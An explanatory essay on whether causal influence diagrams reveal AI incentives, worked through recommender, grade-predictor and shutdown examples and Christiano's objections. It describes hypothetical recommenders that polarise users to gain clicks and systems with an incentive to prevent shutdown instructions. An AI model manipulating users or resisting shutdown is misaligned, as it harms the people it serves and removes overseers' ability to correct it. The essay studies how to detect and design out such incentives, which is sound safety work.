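# Do causal influence diagrams yield insight into AI incentives, or restate the modeller's assumptions?

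## What is a causal influence diagram, and what is the dispute about it?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an AI system decides, what information it has when it decides, what it is rewarded for, and how all of these depend on the surrounding world. AI safety researchers use these graphs to look for incentives. They ask whether a system that is good at getting its reward would gain by using a certain piece of information or by influencing a certain part of its surroundings. The analysis requires only the graph and the assumption that the system is competent, not access to the system's inner workings.

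Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a content recommender as one of their two main examples. An algorithm picks posts for a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They would like it to find posts that suit the user's interests. They would not like it to show polarising material that manipulates the user into clicking more predictably. The diagram has five nodes and six arrows:

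- original user opinions → model of user opinions
- model of user opinions → posts to show
- original user opinions → influenced user opinions
- posts to show → influenced user opinions
- posts to show → clicks
- influenced user opinions → clicks

"Posts to show" is the decision node, which represents what the system chooses. "Clicks" is the utility node, which represents what it tries to maximise. The other three are ordinary variables, called structure nodes or chance nodes depending on the paper. The graph cannot contain cycles, so the user's opinions appear twice, once before the posts and once after.

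Most arrows stand for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the system can observe when it decides. The only information link here comes from the model of user opinions, so the recommender observes an estimate of those opinions rather than the opinions themselves.

The word "causal" matters because many graphs that fit the same statistics differ in what they predict when someone intervenes. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs half the time and grass that is usually healthy when it does. Finding healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90%, but transplanting healthy grass leaves it at 50%. An arrow in either direction would fit the correlation between sprinkler and grass, but only an arrow from sprinkler to grass correctly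 predicts the effect of the transplant. Ordinary influence diagrams guarantee correct predictions about interventions only downstream of the decision, whereas every arrow in a CID has to be causal.

### From the graph to a model with numbers

The graph alone doesn't specify how strongly the posts affect opinions, or in which direction. A structural causal influence model does, by giving each node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term for whatever the analyst has left out. The model also specifies the probabilities of these random terms, which must be independent of one another. The agent supplies the decision node's function, called the policy, which is a rule from observations to decisions. An optimal policy gives the highest expected utility in the model.

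Once a policy is in place, we can also use the model to answer questions about interventions. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. The effects then spread forward along the arrows.

A cut-down recommender with just three nodes (posts, opinion, clicks) is enough to see this work. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a political post leaves the user agitated and an apolitical one leaves the user calm, and suppose the chance of a click is as follows:

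| | Agitated user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Apolitical post | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The recommender observes nothing in this version, so a policy is a choice of post. The political post agitates the user and gets 0.6 clicks on average, while the apolitical one gets 0.4, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. If an intervention, do(opinion = calm), kept the user calm whichever post they saw, the political post would get 0.2 clicks on average and the apolitical one 0.4.

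### Influence: the instrumental control incentive

The recommender in this model changes the user's opinion, but that could be a side effect rather than something it has an incentive to do. To distinguish the two, the definition has to separate the part of the payoff that comes through the user's opinion from the rest.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives in plain language, using a hypothetical in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the variable has an instrumental control incentive. In the example, if the political post stays on the screen but the user has the opinion that an apolitical post would have produced, the click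 rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The influence on opinion therefore affects utility, so the incentive is present.

In symbols, a variable $X$ has an instrumental control incentive if, for some observation $o$ that the agent may receive and some alternative decision $d$, every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U - U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq 0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average under the policy and $U$ is total utility. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ while the actual decision determines everything else.

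The graphical criterion, a test on the graph, is much simpler than the definition. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if there is a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the five-node recommender, clicks (trivially) and influenced user opinions qualify. The original opinions do not, because the system cannot affect them. A pure side effect would not qualify either. If the posts also tired the user, but tiredness did not affect clicks, the system would have no incentive to tire the user, however reliably it did so.

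The graph shows only that an incentive is possible. If the invented numbers are changed so that a political post gets 0.6 clicks and an apolitical one 0.4 whatever the user's mood, the incentive disappears but the graph stays the same. By convention, therefore, a graph *admits* an incentive when at least one compatible choice of numbers produces it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive could arise in a real recommender if more emotional users are easier to predict, because posts that induce strong emotions could then raise the click rate. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which removes the path.

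### Information: d-separation and useless links

The other three incentives depend on which observations are worth having. This is harder to determine from a graph, because influence runs only forward along arrows while information can also run backward (wet ground is evidence of rain). The standard tool is d-separation, a rule for deciding whether learning one variable could provide information about another, given what is already known. Applying it means tracing the paths between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, and checking each intermediate node.

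Suppose a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, and a security company calls when it rings. "Burglar → alarm → call" is a chain. The call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows whether the alarm rang, so knowing the middle node blocks the path. In a fork, one cause has two effects, and each effect is evidence about the other until the common cause is known. In a collider, two causes share an effect, as in "burglar → alarm ← earthquake". The causes are independent until one learns that the alarm rang or that the company called, which opens the path. Learning of an earthquake then makes a burglar less likely. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent whatever probabilities the model uses. If any path stays open, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

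Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, apply this to a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone.

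A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding would raise the best attainable utility. To test for this, we add an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one, and check whether the variable is d-connected (not d-separated) to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. The step count passes because the path "step count ← physical activity → fitness" is open. The walking distance fails because it is connected to utility only through the step count, which the system already observes. Physical activity also passes, even though the system has no sensor for it. In practice, this means the system may try to infer physical activity from what it does observe. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent can't observe the result of a choice before making it.

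A link such as the one from walking distance to the recommendation is called nonrequisite. Some optimal policy ignores it, so it can be deleted for the analysis. Deleting all such links gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph, which the two remaining criteria use.

A variable has *value of control* if setting it, or more generally choosing the function that determines it, would raise the best attainable utility. The criterion is a directed path from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Physical activity qualifies because it affects fitness directly. The tracker's firmware qualifies because better firmware makes the step count more accurate, which improves the recommendation. Walking distance does not qualify because its only path to fitness went through the link just deleted.

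Value of information and value of control often coincide, but a variable can have one without the other. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them some other way makes nobody fitter. The skill of the tracker's designer has value of control, since a better designer would have produced a better tracker. It has no value of information to someone who already knows the firmware completely, because knowing about the designer would tell them nothing more.

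Value of control takes no account of what the agent can do, so in the recommender graph even the user's original opinions have it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, saw this as a shortcoming of the 2019 analysis. Under that analysis, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. They introduced two concepts that are limited to what the agent can do, the control incentive, renamed the "instrumental control incentive", and the response incentive.

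A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The criterion is a directed path from the variable to the decision in the minimal reduction, so the variable must reach the decision through an observation that is worth using.

The second main example in *Agent Incentives* shows how a response incentive differs from value of information. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model's inputs are the applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that quality affects the grade, while gender affects none of these. The link from gender to the prediction is therefore nonrequisite and is removed. The link from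 high school stays, so the path from race through high school to the predicted grade stays too. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, although both have a directed path to the prediction in the original graph.

Race has no value of information here, because it adds nothing to the prediction of the grade once the high school is known. If the high school is removed from the model's inputs, the response incentive on race disappears, because race no longer has any path to the prediction. But race then gains value of information, because it would help the model infer the student's education. An analyst who checked only one of the two concepts would be misled about either design.

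The response incentive is the more direct concern for fairness. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute, such as race, has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some individuals would have received a different decision if that attribute had been different. In other settings, designers want a response incentive. For example, a system that is supposed to shut down on command should have one on its shutdown button.

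They also prove that all four criteria are sound and complete for graphs with a single decision. A criterion is sound if no numbers compatible with the graph can produce an incentive it rules out. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone. Single-decision graphs cover cases such as supervised learning and the one-off choice of a policy for a task with many steps. The criteria show only whether a graph permits an incentive, not how strong the incentive is.

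### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of intelligence collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A conventional decision tree needs a separate branch for each scenario, and there were too many scenarios for that. The diagrams were meant to reduce the number of probability assessments needed, but they also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the method its classic statement in a text reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. They start from the complaint that formal descriptions communicate poorly with most people.

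Researchers in automated reasoning were less enthusiastic about influence diagrams at first. Judea Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributed this to a lack of formal underpinning and explained how research came to focus instead on Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence without decisions or utilities. Pearl's later work on causal models supplied the theory of interventions that CIDs use. The statistician Philip Dawid had combined influence diagrams with causal functions by 2002.

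The diagrams have been applied to AI incentives since 2019, when DeepMind researchers published the fitness-tracker paper. Carey recalls discussing with Tom Everitt in Oxford that year whether Pearl's models might help with problems in AI safety. In the 2019 paper, "observation incentive" means value of information and "intervention incentive" means value of control, and readers will still meet those names. *Agent Incentives* merged that work with the 2020 paper and describes the approach as inverting the perspective. The diagrams had helped people to choose well, and they would now be used to predict what a machine learning system does when trained to optimise an objective.

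### The dispute

Critics object that the diagram already determines the answers before anyone applies a criterion. The grade predictor has no incentive to respond to gender because the analyst drew no arrow from gender to grades. If the analyst added that arrow, an incentive would be possible under the same test. On this view, the hard part is choosing the variables, the arrows and the level of detail, which the analyst does by judgement, and the mathematics only restates that judgement in another form. Defenders reply that drawing a diagram makes assumptions explicit, so a colleague can object to a missing arrow. They also argue that diagrams allow designs to be compared. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that different algorithms and ways of training lead to different diagrams, so one can identify the designs with problematic incentives and look for better ones. Both sides accept that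 the analyst has to know the causal relationships before applying the method. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation, but consider it less serious than it sounds because many of those relationships follow directly from how the designers set up the agent and its objective.

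## What does a correct diagram tell us that we did not put into it?

Even when a diagram has every relevant variable and the right arrows, the criterion for instrumental control incentives does little more than restate what the analyst drew. This is less true of the criteria for value of information and response incentives, because they depend on how arrows combine, and even specialists get that wrong.

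An analyst who draws the recommender graph has to decide that posts affect opinions and that opinions affect clicks. The instrumental control criterion requires a path from posts through opinions to clicks, which consists of only those two arrows. Anyone who accepts both arrows already accepts that the recommender might gain clicks by influencing opinions.

The proofs are short for the same reason. The criterion is sound because, if no path runs from the decision through the variable to utility, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change utility. Giving the variable the value it would have had under another decision then makes no difference to utility, so there is no incentive. To prove completeness, Carey takes any graph with such a path and builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything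 else is zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. Giving the variable the value it would have had under 0 lowers utility to 0, so the incentive is present. In a diagram with fifty nodes, the check might catch a route that the analyst had overlooked, but with the recommender's five nodes, the analyst can see the answer as soon as the diagram is drawn.

### Race in the grade predictor

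The grade predictor is a better test of the critic's claim. Race has no value of information there, because the model already gets the student's high school as an input, yet the graph admits a response incentive on race. That combination is easy to miss, since it seems odd for a predictor to respond to race when observing it wouldn't improve the predictions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The better of two schools was attended by 80% of group A and 30% of group B. Students from the better school get a high grade 70% of the time and students from the other school 40% of the time, whichever group they belong to. The university rewards the model for correctly predicting whether an applicant's grade will be high or low.

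The best rule is to predict "high" for the better school and "low" for the other. Telling the model an applicant's group would not improve this rule, because the chance of a high grade is 70% at the better school and 40% at the other for both groups. But the model predicts a high grade for 80% of group A and 30% of group B. If an intervention moved applicants from group A to group B before they enrolled, at least half of them would get a different prediction.

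Now suppose the university hides the school from the model, leaving only gender. The model then does best by predicting "high" for everyone. Its predictions no longer respond to group, but knowing the group would now improve them slightly.

| Model observes | Accuracy | Accuracy if it also learned the group | Does the prediction respond to group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and gender | 65.5% | 65.5% | Yes |
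| Gender only | 56.5% | 57.5% | No |

The answers differ because learning a variable's value and changing that value are different operations. Once the school is known, learning race adds no information useful for the prediction, but changing race still affects the prediction through the school.

A simpler test would treat race and gender alike. Kusner and colleagues showed in 2017 that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if there is a directed path from the attribute to the decision, and both attributes have one. But a model that used gender would be unfair without being more accurate, whereas unfairness with respect to race is, as Everitt and colleagues put it, incentivised and not just possible.

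A critic can fairly reply that all of this follows from the arrows. But it follows as a theorem follows from axioms, so the analyst could easily have drawn the graph without realising it. The graph also doesn't show how much accuracy the university would lose by hiding the school. The loss is nine percentage points in this example, but it could be different with other numbers and the same graph.

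### What completeness proves

There is some evidence that experts find these inferences hard. In 1999, Nielsen and Jensen published a criterion for deciding which observations an agent needs. Like the current criterion, it tests whether an observation is d-connected to utility, but it includes the observation itself among the things already known. A variable whose value is already known can't provide more information, so taken literally, the criterion rejects every observation. It is unsound because it rules out value of information where it can exist. For example, it would class the high school as useless to the grade predictor, although that is the one input the model needs.

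The accompanying proof has a separate gap, which van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, consider the more important fault. The proof assumes that an observation is worth having if it is d-connected to utility. But d-connection only means that some choice of parameters makes the two statistically dependent, and dependence doesn't guarantee that the observation is useful. Suppose *X* is the toss of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, the agent sets *D* to 0 or 1, and utility is *D* + *X*. Seeing the coin lets the agent predict its utility, but the best choice is *D* = 1 either way, so the observation has no value.

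In another model with the same graph, utility is 1 if *D* matches *X* and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin always gets 1, and an agent that doesn't gets 0.5 on average, so the observation is worth 0.5. A completeness proof must show that every graph that passes the test has at least one model of this matching kind.

For graphs with a single decision, the general construction is a model that generates a random bit and rewards the agent only for matching it. If the path from the observation under test to utility runs through colliders, the agent's other observations contain the bit in scrambled form. The agent can always recover the bit if it also has the observation under test, but can't without it. Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof, and two other groups found the result independently in 2020.

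When a complete criterion fails to rule out an incentive, no other test on the same graph can rule it out. To go further, the analyst needs information about the system that the graph does not contain. A completeness theorem therefore partly describes the limits of diagrams, and critics of diagrams could cite it as readily as defenders.

### Several decisions

Many AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward), make a series of decisions, which makes it much harder to see by eye which information is useful. For example, suppose a scout and a captain have the same goal. The scout reads a weather forecast and reports to the captain, who chooses the route. The report has no other effect. If the captain has also read the forecast, the report is useless, so the scout has no use for the forecast either. But the graph shows this only after we delete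 the link from the scout to the captain. A single pass of the d-separation test over the original graph would keep the scout's link to the forecast, because the weather affects the outcome and so does the scout, through the captain. The criterion for several decisions, due to Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), therefore deletes one useless link at a time and tests the graph again after each deletion.

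Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that this procedure never deletes a link that could be valuable. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for links from chance nodes, that every link that survives is valuable in some model. The difficulty was that a later decision can make an earlier one redundant. If two decisions in a row both observe the coin and only the later one has to match it, the earlier one can ignore the coin without losing utility. Their solution generates a list of random bits and has the earlier decision determine which bit the later one observes. The later decision has to report both the bit's position and its value, so the utility function can use the reported position to check whether the earlier decision matched the coin.

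The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its past decisions. If an agent chooses *D* and then *D′*, and both affect utility, the criterion keeps the link from *D* to *D′*. But the agent can settle on the best value of *D* in advance, so it gains nothing by observing *D* later. The theorem also requires the graph to be *soluble*, which means that the agent can work out the best rule for each decision, in some order, without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. This always holds if the agent remembers everything, and sometimes holds if it forgets. It fails, for example, when two decisions affect the same outcome and the agent makes each without observing the other, because the best rule for each then depends on the rule used for the other.

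Carey, Lee and Evans took up this harder case in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024). They showed that for one class of insoluble graphs, the observations that existing criteria fail to rule out can be valuable. There was still no complete criterion when Carey submitted his thesis in June 2024. Proving one is difficult because information can reach a decision through other decisions, and the proof has to rule out each of these routes separately.

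Whether an agent has an incentive to influence something at one decision can also depend on the policy at another. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9, where one decision sets the first digit and another sets the second. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever happens next. The single-decision criterion can still safely rule incentives out. If there is no path when we treat the other decisions as chance nodes, there is no incentive under any policy.

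Van Merwijk and colleagues apply this machinery to a model in which a human suggests actions to an AI system that is trying to serve the human's goals. They find that the suggestions can have value of information. This makes precise a claim that Milli and colleagues made in 2017, that such a system can learn what the human wants from the human's orders. The result is a useful confirmation of a claim that nobody had doubted.

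### One graph, four answers

The three-node recommender, with new numbers, shows how much a yes-or-no answer leaves open. It can show a polarising post (*D* = 1) or a neutral one (*D* = 0). A polarising post leaves the user with a polarised opinion (*O* = 1) with probability 0.8, and a neutral post does so with probability 0.2. The probability of a click is

$$0.3 + 0.1D + kO,$$

where *k* is the effect of a polarised opinion on clicking. The graph is the same for every value of *k*.

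A polarising post gets 0.4 + 0.8*k* clicks on average and a neutral post gets 0.3 + 0.2*k*, so the polarising post is the better choice when *k* is above about −0.17. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we leave the polarising post on the screen but give the user the opinion that the neutral post would have produced. Clicks are then 0.4 + 0.2*k*.

| *k* | Clicks under the best policy | Clicks if opinion were as after the neutral post | Contribution of the influence on opinion |
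|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.48 | +0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.4008 | 0.4002 | +0.0006 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.39 | −0.03 |

With *k* = 0.4, the case designers worry about, a third of the clicks come from the change in opinion. With *k* = 0.001, the incentive is present by definition but amounts to six clicks in ten thousand. With *k* = 0, there is no incentive, although the path is still in the graph.

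In the last row, polarised users click less, so the recommender would do better if its posts did not affect opinions. It shows the polarising post anyway because the post's direct appeal outweighs the loss. There is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the definition requires only that the two click rates differ. Carey and colleagues explained the definition, "to a first approximation", as meaning that the agent can benefit from controlling the variable or would lose by being unable to control it, but in this row the agent would gain 0.03 clicks by losing its influence on opinion.

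If *k* falls further, to −0.2, the neutral post becomes the better choice, with 0.26 clicks against 0.24. There is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but now the system gains by leaving the user unpolarised. The same verdict therefore covers a system that gains clicks by polarising people, one that polarises them even though their polarisation reduces its clicks, and one that has a reason not to polarise them.

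Finding no path is therefore more informative than finding one. If there is no path, no strength or direction of effect anywhere in the graph can produce the incentive. If there is a path, the incentive might be large, negligible or absent, and it might point either way. In this example, the incentive disappears only when *k* = 0, so there is normally an incentive of some size. Carey suggests that something similar may hold in general, by analogy with a theorem that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, but says that nobody has established it. Even if it is true, designers could not use it to infer the incentive's size or direction.

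### Christiano's objections

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on this line of research in an online question-and-answer session. He thought it was a good idea to apply such analysis to reinforcement learning systems before deploying them, and valuable to get researchers thinking formally about these questions. He also had three doubts, which he described as half-baked. A researcher working on causal incentives replied, largely agreeing with him on the facts but more optimistic about what they implied.

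Christiano's first doubt was that most systems people want to deploy will have problematic control incentives, so developers can't use the criteria to filter out dangerous designs. For example, a tutoring program rewarded for exam results has to improve them by changing what its pupils believe, which is what the product is meant to do.

The reply conceded that nobody could remove control incentives on every variable. The more modest aim was to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive or why that is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof would also be useful because it would justify putting resources into other approaches. The reply admitted that the group had done little on safety problems in the previous year, partly because the projects had to fit into people's doctorates.

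Carey and Everitt have since done some of this work, using CIDs to analyse shutdown in a 2023 paper that forms part of Carey's thesis. They proved that a system cannot harm its overseer if the system obeys shutdown instructions and acts cautiously, and the overseer is vigilant. They also showed why removing an incentive may not be enough. A method called utility indifference compensates the system when someone tells it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction, but it does not fully secure the behaviour that designers want.

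The same problem arises with the recommender. Carey describes a redesign that rewards the system for the clicks it would have got if the user had seen inert posts that left their opinion unchanged. Suppose the neutral post serves as the inert post and *k* is 0.4. The polarising post then scores 0.48 and the neutral post 0.38. The system no longer has an incentive to influence opinion, but it still shows the polarising post, and users become as polarised as before. Carey notes that such redesigns work only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and that it is still an open question when this holds.

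Christiano's second doubt followed from the first. If the incentives will be there anyway, developers need to know exactly what they are and how the system responds to them, and once they know that, it is less clear that they need a general framework. The reply was that more specific quantities were indeed needed, and that one possibility was to ask whether a particular decision brings about a particular outcome.

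Formal definitions of intent go some way towards this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024) ask whether influence on a variable is why the agent prefers its policy to another. In Carey's version, the test is whether the preferred policy would do no better than the alternative if it lost that influence. With *k* = 0.4, the recommender has no intent to influence opinion in either sense. The polarising post would beat the neutral one by 0.48 to 0.38 even if it changed nobody's mind, and the neutral post would still lose, by 0.62 to 0.72, if it could produce the same opinions. Without the post's direct appeal (the 0.1*D* term), the recommender would have intent under both definitions. Intent therefore distinguishes between cases that the instrumental control incentive does not, but Carey proves that the two have the same graphical criterion, so the graph cannot show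 the difference.

The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is, and strength is hard to measure by other means. The third column of the table describes a user who sees the polarising post but holds the opinion that the neutral post would have given them. No experiment can produce that user, because the same person cannot be shown only the neutral post and also only the polarising one. The calculation worked only because the model assumes that the random factors behind opinions and clicks are independent.

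Without such assumptions, even perfect experiments can leave the answer open. Suppose a sprinkler raises the proportion of healthy lawns from 10% to 90%. This could be because nine lawns in ten thrive only with the sprinkler and the tenth only without it, or because eight in ten need the sprinkler, one thrives regardless and one always dies. Every experiment on the sprinkler would give the same results in both cases. But the chance that a healthy, watered lawn would have been healthy without water is zero in the first case and one in nine in the second. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of incentives will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

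The third doubt was that the approach misses many important incentives, so nobody should rely on it for assurance. Christiano's example involved one system that predicts the world and another that optimises those predictions. The reply accepted the general point and named two projects meant to address it, one on side effects and one on diagrams with several agents.

Carey's thesis introduces *impact incentives*, which came out of the project on side effects. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. A variable has an impact incentive if, in at least some circumstances, every optimal policy shifts it from its value under the baseline by more than the threshold. The agent need not gain anything from the change. The recommender with *k* = 0 has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, so an analyst who looked only for those incentives would find no problem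 with it. Yet its best policy leaves 80% of users polarised, compared with 20% if it always showed the neutral post.

The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is that the decision has a directed path to the variable and a directed path to utility, which need not be the same path. This is even less selective than the instrumental control criterion, because everything downstream of the decision qualifies as long as the decision affects utility at all. The new concept covers the harm that the old one missed, but applying its criterion amounts to listing what the agent is able to affect.

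The analysis does show one consequence that designers could easily overlook. A common proposal for limiting side effects is to penalise the system for moving a variable away from its baseline. With *k* = 0, a penalty worth more than 0.1 clicks would make the recommender choose the neutral post. But the penalty is part of the system's utility, so it creates a path from the decision through opinion to utility where there may have been none. The system now has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because it gains by keeping opinion close to the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate if, for example, other people's content is driving users to extremism and the designers want the recommender to counteract it. It is less welcome if users are simply developing new interests.

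*Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds on the earlier multi-agent work with causal games, which extend CIDs to agents with different goals. An analyst can use them to check, for instance, whether an intervention would raise one agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The paper also gives sound and complete graphical criteria for when one agent's best policy depends on another's. These criteria use added nodes for the agents' decision rules, which let the graph show one agent adapting to another.

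This provided the diagrams that the reply had promised, but a full account of incentives in them was still future work when Carey finished his thesis. He expects that account to change the single-agent verdicts in both directions. If part of the environment is a rational opponent, it will behave in fewer ways than an arbitrary chance node could, so some incentives that the single-agent criteria allow may be impossible. But an opponent that knows the agent's policy can also react to it, and that influence may run along a route missing from the original graph. An incentive could then exist even though the original graph has no path that satisfies the single-agent criterion.

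## Can two reasonable diagrams of one system give opposite answers?

Two careful people can draw the same system differently, and a criterion may then rule out an incentive in one diagram and allow it in the other. Researchers who use the method have published several examples. In the four examples below, the answer depends on whether an arrow is present, which way it points, how developers trained one component, and which part of the system counts as the agent. The examples don't all support the critic equally, because in some of them one of the two diagrams is wrong.

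### An arrow from gender to grades

The grade predictor's graph admits no response incentive on gender because Everitt and colleagues assume that gender affects neither a student's schooling nor the grade.

Suppose a colleague believes that gender does affect grades at this university, perhaps because some courses mark men and women differently, and adds an arrow from gender to grade, leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged. This creates a path from gender to the predictor's accuracy (gender → grade → accuracy) that knowing the school does not block. The link from gender to the prediction is therefore requisite and stays in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on gender.

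In the previous section's invented example, 40% of students at the weaker school get a high grade, so the model predicts "low" for all of them. With the new arrow, that 40% can be the average of 55% for women and 25% for men, in equal numbers. The best rule for that school is then to predict "high" for women and "low" for men, so a woman would have received a different prediction if she had been a man. If the split is only 45% to 35%, the best prediction is "low" for both, and there is no response incentive at that school, although the arrow is still correct.

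The analyst who leaves out the arrow therefore makes the stronger claim, that gender has exactly zero effect on grades, and the reassuring verdict depends on that claim. The analyst who draws the arrow claims only that gender may have an effect, of any size.

Adding an arrow from gender to high school, which the diagram needs if some of the schools are single-sex, would also reverse the verdict. The direct link from gender to the prediction is still useless, but gender now affects the prediction through the school, just as race does. The choice of correction matters to a designer because hiding gender from the model removes the response incentive if the diagram has only the arrow from gender to grade, but not if it has the arrow from gender to high school, since the model still receives the school as an input.

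This disagreement is about facts the university could check. The original diagram implies that men and women from the same school get the same spread of grades, and student records could show that they don't. The critic is right that the arrow determines the answer, but the analyst's choice of arrow has to fit the facts.

### Same behaviour, different arrows

Records of a system's behaviour can't always show which diagram is right. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of diagrams. The two diagrams in each pair imply the same joint probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, but only one gives the correct incentives.

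One pair of diagrams differs in whether a variable has an arrow to utility. Suppose political posts always agitate users and get clicks 60% of the time, while apolitical posts always leave users calm and get clicks 40% of the time. One analyst thinks agitation causes the extra clicks and draws posts → opinion → clicks. Another thinks the headlines attract the clicks and agitation is a by-product, and draws separate arrows from posts to opinion and from posts to clicks. The first graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion because it has a path from posts to clicks through opinion, but the second has no such path, so the criterion rules the incentive out.

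The company can't learn who is right by varying its posts, because every user who sees a political post becomes agitated. The analysts disagree only about a user who sees a political post and stays calm. That user would click 40% of the time if agitation drives the clicks and 60% of the time if headlines do.

This tie is exact only if posts completely determine opinions. If a few users stayed calm after a political post, the company could compare them with the agitated ones, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

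The two diagrams in the other pair differ in the direction of one arrow. They model a garden watering system that observes whether the ground is wet and then decides whether to water. The plants' health depends on the wetness of the ground and on the watering. Rain wets the ground, so the correct arrow runs from rain to wet ground. Rain then affects an observation that is useful for the decision, so the graph admits a response incentive on rain. It also admits value of control, because rain affects the plants through the ground. If the analyst reverses the arrow, rain has no outgoing arrows, and the criteria rule out both the response incentive and the value of control.

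Adding noise doesn't settle which way the arrow should point, because a model with the arrow in either direction can reproduce any joint probabilities of rain and wet ground. Wet ground obviously doesn't cause rain, but the direction is much less obvious between, for example, a user's mood and the time they spend on a website.

Both diagrams in each pair satisfy the weaker notion of causality that Heckerman and Shachter proposed for influence diagrams in the 1990s, so that convention doesn't rule out the misleading one. CIDs have a stricter rule, that every arrow must be causal, which makes one diagram in each pair wrong. To identify which one, someone has to intervene on a variable other than the decision, or already know how that part of the world works.

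### How the click predictor learned

The redesigned recommender, which Everitt and colleagues would reward for predicted clicks, is a harder case for defenders because both verdicts come with the same diagram. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but the new utility node, predicted clicks, has arrows from the posts and from the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow leaves the later opinions, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on them.

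*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this conclusion depends on where the click predictor came from, which the diagram doesn't show. An online comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's critique of the redesign, gives an example that illustrates the difference. A recommender chooses five posts and suggests them one at a time, and a user who declines a suggestion leaves the site. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and from then on they click on every panda post.

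The commenter's point was that the redesigned recommender would show cats, because it ignores the effect of the first panda post on later clicks. That is right if the developers trained the predictor on posts offered singly. But suppose they fitted it to logs of whole sessions instead. The predictor still takes only the posts and the user's original opinions as inputs, yet it gives a different answer:

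| How the predictor was made | Predicted clicks, five cat posts | Predicted clicks, five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| From posts offered singly | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| From logs of whole sessions | 0.97 | 2.00 |

With the predictor built from session logs, the recommender shows panda posts because they change users' minds. If reading them had no effect on users, the logs would average 0.66 clicks per series of panda posts, and the recommender would choose cats.

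The theorem behind the criterion still holds. Once the predictor is fixed, changing one user's opinion makes no difference to predicted clicks, so by the formal definition neither recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the definition no longer covers what the designers were worried about.

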